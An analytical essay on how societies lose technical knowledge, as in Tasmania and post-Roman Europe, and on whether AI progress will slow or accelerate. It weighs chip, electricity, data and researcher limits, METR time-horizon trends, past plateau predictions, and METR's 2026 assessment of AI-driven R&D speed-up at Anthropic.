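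More recent theory suggests that knowledge can collapse without any fall in population. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025), by Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, models a population of constant size in which people invent things, learn from others and die. The number of cultural traits grows steadily and then, at random times, drops almost to zero. The model assumes that each learner acquires everything the other person knows, which they admit is unrealistic. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that a population shrank just because its culture lost many skills.

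### When a technique stops paying

In Henrich's model, learners keep practising a skill, but their copies get worse. Aiyar and colleagues describe skills being lost because people stop practising them when the work no longer pays. This can happen even if everyone is good at the work, and even if it stops paying only temporarily.

In their model of a pre-industrial economy, each technique makes one kind of good, and using it has a fixed cost, such as running a workshop. A larger population buys more, so more techniques can cover their costs. More techniques raise output, which supports a larger population. Population and the number of techniques therefore grow together until the land can support no more people.

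A drought or an epidemic then reduces the population. With fewer customers, some techniques no longer cover their costs, so people abandon them. The crucial assumption is that practitioners pass on only what they use, so a technique that goes unused for one generation is lost. When the drought ends, the land is as good as before but people know fewer techniques. The population recovers only partly until people rediscover old methods or invent new ones.

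If the land stays equally productive, the number of viable techniques is proportional to L^(a/(1+a)), where L is the population and a, which lies between 0 and ½, describes how strongly output responds to making more of each good. If a is 0.4, a value invented for illustration, halving the population cuts the number of viable techniques by about 18%. If people rediscover techniques at 1% per generation, also an invented figure, replacing the lost ones takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. A disaster that lasts one generation can therefore set a society back for centuries. If knowledge survived without use, recovery would take only as long as the population took to grow back.

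This changes how we should read Fortier-Dubois's point that technologies disappear when people stop caring about them. In the model, people do stop paying for a technique for a while, but when they want it again, nobody can supply it.

### Europe after Rome

Aiyar and colleagues apply the model to Europe after the Roman Empire declined. According to the 1979 estimates they use, Europe's population fell to nearly half its level of the first two centuries AD and did not recover fully until early in the second millennium. Economic activity seems to have followed a similar path. Lead pollution in Greenland's ice, largely from mining and metalworking, fell after the western empire collapsed and rose again once the population began to recover. Finds of watermills peak in the 2nd and 3rd centuries.

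These measurements show that people were producing less, but not that they had forgotten how, since a smaller population would smelt less lead even if every smith remembered the whole craft. Evidence of lost skills has to come from particular techniques, and the best example in Aiyar and colleagues is fired brick. Roman builders had bricks made in advance and brought to the site, a division of labour that needed a steady flow of large projects. Builders north of the Alps seem to have stopped using fired brick altogether from about the 5th century, and they did not take it up again until the first half of the 12th. Roman concrete disappeared from the region at about the same time as brick.

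Large buildings also took much longer to finish in the Middle Ages. The Baths of Caracalla in Rome had a main building 228 metres long and 38.5 metres high, and builders put up the whole complex in five years, between 211 and 216. Medieval cathedrals of comparable size took 65 years at Laon, 87 at Notre-Dame in Paris and 98 at Salisbury. Lost techniques probably explain only part of the difference. An emperor could pay for a huge workforce all at once, while a cathedral chapter often had to wait for money.

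The brick evidence also has a weakness, because the break was north of the Alps and Europe was never isolated as Tasmania was. If builders further south still knew how to make brick, northerners could have hired them as soon as anyone wanted brick buildings. Low demand might then explain most of the 700-year gap, and lost knowledge only part of it. Aiyar and colleagues acknowledge that ideas kept reaching Europe through trade and travel, but their model leaves this out.

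The model also depends on knowledge being held mainly in people's heads, as it was before printing and widespread schooling. Aiyar and colleagues think the mechanism may still apply in a modern economy to what workers learn on the job. Each generation of workers would pass this knowledge to the next, and a large shift in employment could interrupt this.

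## The view that AI progress will slow as its inputs run short

AI progress could slow without any loss of knowledge. Each year developers have used far more chips, electricity, money, text and researchers than the year before, and the world cannot keep increasing the supply at that rate. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation updated in October 2026, expects this growth to continue until at least 2028 but not much beyond 2030. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that does almost all mental work better than people. The article still puts the chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years at roughly 40%. It concludes that by about 2028 to 2032, either AI will be good enough to keep its own progress going or progress will slow.

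Some of the recent growth in AI's inputs can't be repeated. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast amounts of text were in digital form. AI developers could take a growing share of what existed, and the world's AI computing capacity has risen about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. But once AI uses most of an industry's output, its use can grow only as fast as the industry does.

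### Chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced factories used to make chips mostly for phone makers, so AI chip production could grow by taking over that capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now use about half of it. Once AI chip production doubles again, supply will depend on how fast TSMC can build and equip new factories. These need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and TSMC's machines all come from one company, ASML.

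Even at maximum output, ASML may supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or a little over 1.5, a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a data collection from a research institute that tracks the industry, shows that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown far faster than that since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year.

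Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because developers have used a growing share of the available chips for each training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that a leading run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing power. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year while installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold, so the share was roughly doubling every year. At that rate it would reach 100% in a little over five years.

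Developers have also lengthened training runs, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. They could then put more chips into each run, but that would use up the remaining share sooner.

The usual reply is that enough demand will bring more chip factories. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years came to only $150 billion, and it could spend much more if AI earned trillions. But factories take years to build, so the money would have to arrive well before the shortage.

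### Electricity and money

At current rates of sale, AI chips will use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, which also cites a forecast of 8.4%. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more. The United States could build the power plants, but regulation, a shortage of skilled workers or local opposition might delay them. Constantin (2026) reports in the *Stanford AI100 report* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

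Price is less of an obstacle, because electricity makes up a small part of the cost of running AI. Companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it, which would make many otherwise uneconomic sources worth using. However, paying more wouldn't resolve planning disputes over power plants.

Money is not yet short either. 80,000 Hours expects the largest training runs of about 2028 to cost around $10 billion, and the leading AI models already bring in about $100 billion a year. Making the runs another hundred times bigger would cost trillions of dollars. Investors might supply that if revenue keeps rising as it has. It rose threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September.

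A panel of experts was more doubtful in November 2026. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks such a panel to assess the field every five years. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel could not find AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". This is consistent with rising revenue, because spending on chips and data centres has also reached record levels. The next rounds of investment therefore depend on investors' confidence in returns that most of them have yet to see.

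### Why bigger projects take longer

Investors who are unsure of their returns will want to see results before committing more money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that this caution and longer construction times will together slow the growth of compute. Investors will probably fund a tenfold expansion, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide about the next one, rather than fund a thousandfold expansion at once. Each wait will be longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build.

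| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have an existing chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
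| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Adjusting for lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035. The delay is so long because the extra waiting accumulates with each round of investment.

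The figures are rough, and the article gives the main one as about a year in most places but as eight months in a passage on uncertainty. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Investors also may not need to wait for each result if tests of new models become good enough to predict how much those models will earn.

Chip sales have not slowed so far. Measured in computing power, they were still doubling every nine months in October 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the longest delays come from building chip factories, and developers are only now approaching spending on that scale.

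### Text and researchers

Developers train language models first on text that people have written, much of it from the internet. *AI in 2030* puts the growth of training datasets at 2.7-fold a year, and people write far too slowly to keep up. The AI100 panel concluded that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The panel sees developers turning to reasoning, in which a model uses more computation to work through each problem. Constantin adds that the panel expects better algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

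The main reply is that training models to reason has already eased the shortage of text. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. Training on unchecked AI output can damage a model, but here the check removes the errors. Training on human text also still works. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger first stage of training.

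*The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the university's other regular survey of the field, concluded in the spring that AI capability was not reaching a plateau. Both reports can be right, because an input can become scarce some time before progress in capability slows.

However, making new training data this way takes a great deal of compute, so it replaces a shortage of text with more demand for chips. It also brought a gain that developers cannot repeat. In 2024 this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could increase it very quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

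Researchers are the slowest input to produce. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025, though not all of them do research. At that rate of growth, it would have some 300,000 by 2033. The supply of talent will last until the end of the decade, according to 80,000 Hours. After that, growth in the workforce will probably slow unless AI can do the researchers' work.

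### How much slower progress would be

Suppose capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, so that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always brings the same gain. Suppose also that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two.

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, an 81-fold increase takes ln 81 / ln g years. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year while efficiency still triples, g is 4.5 and the increase takes about 2.9 years instead of two. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If both grow only 1.5-fold, g is 2.25 and the increase takes about 5.4 years. Similarly, 80,000 Hours estimates that two years of progress would take three to five years if chip production became the limit,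 and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply.

Even in the worst of these cases, capability still rises each year by 37% of what it gained before, so this is a slowdown rather than a plateau. Capability would plateau only if effective compute stopped growing altogether. Even if chip production stopped growing, factories would still make the same number of chips every year, and the world's stock would keep growing at least until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

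### Time horizons with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Their model has two equations:

- Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The horizon depends only on effective compute.
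- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A large β means that new ideas quickly become harder to find, and a large λ means that extra experiments help a lot.

When compute grows steadily, the second equation settles into a pattern in which efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, then

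growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so any difference in horizon should come from compute. Their theory predicts that the points will lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line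 flattened slightly at the top, so they call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

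If the flattening in the test is real, AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Counting human researchers as a second input makes less difference. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast assumes a horizon that doubles every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports a doubling every four months since 2024. If growth in the horizon were strictly proportional to growth in compute, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount, but worldwide chip sales show no sign of that. A defender of the model could reply that the compute used for reinforcement learning grew much faster than total compute while it was catching up. In that case the recent pace is temporary, and the forecast's dates are too late but the slowdown it predicts is still coming.

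A deeper objection is that compute may not be what limits research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI has a good chance of being able to improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would no longer apply if that happened. Their version with human researchers doesn't settle the matter, because its research staff grows 1.6-fold a year and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster.

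### Work without checkable answers

Progress could also slow for some kinds of work even if chips remained plentiful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one, as in mathematics and much of programming. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, because its results take years to appear and depend on many other things. Sceptics therefore expect AI to become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, ill-defined ones that need a lot of background knowledge.

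Most office jobs include many tasks whose results are hard to check. If coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so output rises only 1.8-fold. Once AI had taken over the checkable tasks, revenue from it would stop growing. Investors would then have less reason to pay for larger models, and the lack of capital would slow progress on everything else.

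People who expect faster progress reply that the skills carry over to some extent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it specifically for that. Developers can also have an AI grade answers that no simple program can check, since recognising a good strategy is easier than thinking of one. However, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports clear success for AI-made training data only where answers are easy to verify. A model trained on an AI's grades may also learn the grader's mistakes.

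The measurements so far support the reply. METR found that AI was improving about as fast on the messier tasks in its collection as on the tidy ones, though from a lower level. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. By May he was saying that AI agents did in hours or days what had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. But METR's messier tasks still have a defined end and are far shorter than a year-long project. The sceptics' claim is about that longer work, and there is little evidence on it either way.

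### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

If AI could do AI research, the shortage of researchers would disappear, and better algorithms might make up for scarce chips. In the extreme case, each generation of AI would build a better one in less time than the last took. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that this feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, let alone accelerate.

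Much of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At about 15 minutes, the success rate was 80%. Naam compares this with METR's finding that Mythos had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. He acknowledges that the tasks are different, but the twelvefold gap suggests that benchmarks make AI look much more independent than it is in real research. According to Anthropic's data, its models similarly help with or lead more than 90% of research tasks but complete none of them entirely alone.

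Naam also expects each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the last. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more copies doesn't solve this, because extra agents finish work sooner but add less and less ability to solve harder problems.

The equations above give a rough check on his estimate. If compute is fixed, AI does all the research, and research labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, then progress speeds up only when α × λ/β is greater than 1, where α is the weight of labour, as opposed to compute, in research. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64. On those numbers, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before, as Naam says, but the feedback would need to be only about 1.6 times stronger for progress to start speeding up. It might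 already be strong enough if better AI researchers have better ideas, because the calculation includes only the amount of labour they supply.

Naam's critics think the weakness will not last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is much like mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve just as suddenly at AI research. METR has already attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. OpenAI's figures cover only the first seven months of 2026, so they do not rule out such a jump.

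Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, so his argument is more against an explosion than for a slowdown. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time each feedback cycle takes would have to shrink towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away. Even if feedback is too weak for either kind of growth, AI could still do the work of researchers whom companies can no longer hire, which would delay the slowdown without producing an explosion.

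## The view that AI progress will continue or speed up

Forecasters who expect AI to keep improving accept that particular methods and inputs run short. They argue that whenever one source of gains has weakened, developers have found another, and that AI now helps them look. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new source has appeared every one or two years recently, and a deeper advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade.

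### How one source of gains followed another

Until about 2024, most gains came from larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text. More compute allows more parameters and more text, so the model can pick up subtler patterns. The chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in three months could have trained about 300,000 models as good as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, in the same time.

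Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains a model to solve them, whereas pretraining teaches it to continue a text plausibly. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, has it write out its reasoning, and adjusts the parameters to make reasoning that reached the right answer more likely. This didn't seem to work before 2023, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer to reinforce, so larger pretraining runs had to come first.

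Reinforcement learning also eased the shortage of human text, and was cheap at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about $1 million worth of compute on it for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The gains were large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got 70% right, about as many as people with a PhD in the field.

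More reliable reasoning made longer reasoning worthwhile. OpenAI's GPT-4o could do about a minute's worth of human-speed thinking before its errors piled up, whereas the later o1 could do about an hour's worth. Developers could now get a better answer to an important question by using more compute on it, without training a bigger model. They could also train the next model on the answers, so that it produced them without the long reasoning. DeepMind used essentially this method to make its AlphaZero program superhuman at the board game Go.

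A model that only answers questions can't carry out a long job, so developers turned models into agents by adding software that gives them a memory and tools such as a web browser. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, records the result and revises the plan. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job only 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a nearly useless agent useful, and reinforcement learning provided that gain.

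### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon shows how these gains added up. METR (2026) re-estimated the figures in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table uses its estimates for GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and figures from the newsletter Understanding AI for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview reflects the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

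| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Over 16 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the year the trend starts. From 2019 it is 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. From 2023 it is 131 days, and from 2024 it is 89 days. Over a full year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

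The recent growth rates are uncertain. Changing the tasks and the testing software cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under three hours to about twelve. Still, METR has seen no evidence that growth in the horizon is slowing, so it rejects an S-curve fit.

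Epoch AI finds a similar speedup using a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

### The record of plateau calls

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger language models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy, and that scaling laws were observations that might not continue to hold. His evidence included results from Google and DeepMind showing that bigger models gained little in truthfulness or common sense. He recommended combining deep learning with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

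GPT-4 came out a year later and beat most high-school students on college entrance exams. It also solved Winograd schemas, a test that researchers in the 2010s thought required real common sense. Marcus was right that models would keep making things up, and the best systems now do use calculators, program code and proof checkers. But deep learning kept improving despite the wall he described.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer fairly consistently what happens to the object, and GPT-4 could do so easily.

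The reports of late 2024 had better evidence. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement.

The reports were largely right about pretraining, but many readers took them to mean that AI as a whole was stalling. OpenAI had already previewed o1 in September. In December, *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story about delays to GPT-5 on the same day that OpenAI announced o3. o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which o1 had solved almost none.

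When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users and commentators found it disappointing. In *The New Yorker*, Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI would not get much better. People were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, and the improvement seemed small after years of anticipation. On METR's revised figures, GPT-5's time horizon was 77% longer than o3's, equivalent to doubling about every four and a half months. That was slower than the trend since 2024 but faster than the long-run trend. GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than three times as long as GPT-5's.

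Opinions of agents went through the same cycle. OpenAI had called 2025 the year of agents, but by the end of that year many people were mocking the phrase. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents slop and expected them to take another decade. Two months later he tried some newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

Even forecasters who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 models had saturated the benchmark, including its hardest tier.

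### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment but accepted free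 use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

**Method.** The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it places about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In a common form of that technique, a model with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

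1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Analysts choose the abilities and difficulties that best match the observed scores. A model doesn't need to take every test, so the scale can extend from old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones. To detect a speed-up, they plot ability against time, fit one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

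The slope after October 2025 was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Anthropic had published a figure of about 1.7, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The scale has no natural unit, so analysts can't tell from the scores alone whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten near the bottom. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models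 may be less tuned to public benchmarks than its competitors'.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate.

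Employees gave mixed accounts. One researcher said AI had made it practical to try many ideas that used to take a day or two each to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. AI mostly assisted people and rarely did research alone, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

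A large gain in coding output can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree, calculates that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good as before. But researchers also need compute for their experiments, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress. For such reasons, *My picture of the present in AI*, published earlier in 2026, put the overall speed-up from AI at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

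METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

An earlier disclosure shows the effect of such secrecy. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models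 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further AI progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident in this conclusion.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving later. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024.

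This fits the lower estimate for all developers combined. It could be true even if total compute didn't grow faster, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more. But METR saw data on each kind of training and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so both explanations could be partly right. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Even if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress is now faster than before, but there would be less reason to expect it to speed up again.

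### What failed calls say about the next one

Suppose someone starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for predictions that AI progress will plateau. If the first n predictions all fail, the chance that the next one is right is 1/(n + 2). This chance starts at 50% and falls to 20% after the failure of the three best-known predictions, made in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

Few people should start at 50%, though. A forecaster who already thought that only one plateau call in ten was right, and gave that belief the weight of ten past cases, would go from 10% to about 8% (1/13) after the three failures. Even that change may be too large, because the three calls came from overlapping groups of critics with similar arguments and so amount to fewer than three independent tests. People who expect fast progress also have a reason to collect failed plateau calls and forget failed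 predictions of a breakthrough.

Past premature announcements of a plateau are better evidence about the critics who made them than about AI. If critics announce a plateau nearly every year, their next announcement provides little information, but a plateau is no less likely than it was. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a plateau starting next year is 5%, and that critics announce a plateau in 90% of the years before a real one and in 60% of other years. An announcement should then raise the chance from 5% to about 7%. One would also expect a long run of premature announcements before a real plateau, since someone always calls it too soon.

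Critics who said in 2024 that AI was reaching a plateau were right that one method was yielding less, but they inferred too much about the field as a whole. So a forecaster who hears that reinforcement learning is faltering should ask what else developers could scale up before concluding that AI has reached a plateau.

### Regularity or luck

80,000 Hours argues that new methods keep arriving because researchers notice when a method is weakening and start looking for another, and every year they have had more colleagues and more compute to look with. The argument is plausible, but it depends on growth in the number of researchers and the amount of compute, which may slow.

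The history is also too short to show how often new sources of gains appear. If they arrive at random at a steady average rate, and reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents count as three arrivals between 2020 and 2026, the 90% confidence interval for the average gap runs from nine months to about seven years. But longer reasoning and agents both became useful because reinforcement learning made models more reliable, so all three could be counted as a single arrival. The interval would then run from 15 months to more than a century.

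The pace of progress also depends on when new methods arrive. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, made time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. Its author believes this gain required almost no extra resources, since compute didn't grow faster, and expected a slowdown in 2026–27. Anthropic's 2026 results don't show a slowdown, but the forecast period isn't over. The next new method could require just as few extra resources, or it could arrive several years after gains from current methods have weakened.

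AI that helps with research makes a long gap before the next major method less likely, because it can test more ideas. But it has mostly sped up work that people direct, and METR's findings don't show that it can find that method itself.

### Beyond well-specified tasks

Both the time horizon and Anthropic's index rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting levels. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge all of their work than when automatic tests score it. The twelvefold gap between METR's benchmark and OpenAI's own research tasks may also be growing. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend extrapolated from METR's chart.

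AI also shows signs of progress on work without a checkable answer. In March 2026 *The New York Times* found that most people preferred AI's writing to passages by celebrated novelists, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. The comparison used short passages, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could write a good novel.

Customers are also paying for much more AI, which suggests that it helps with real work. But faster growth in total revenue doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming useful faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company grows any faster.

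## Whether modern industries forget

Tasmania before European contact and Europe after the fall of Rome had no printed manuals, engineering schools or technical archives. Rich industrial countries have all three, and the two general views about technology lead to different predictions about them. If knowledge is safe once people have written it down and many understand it, such a country should be able to resume making almost anything it has made before. It should struggle to restart whatever it has stopped making, even with full archives, if skills decay without practice.

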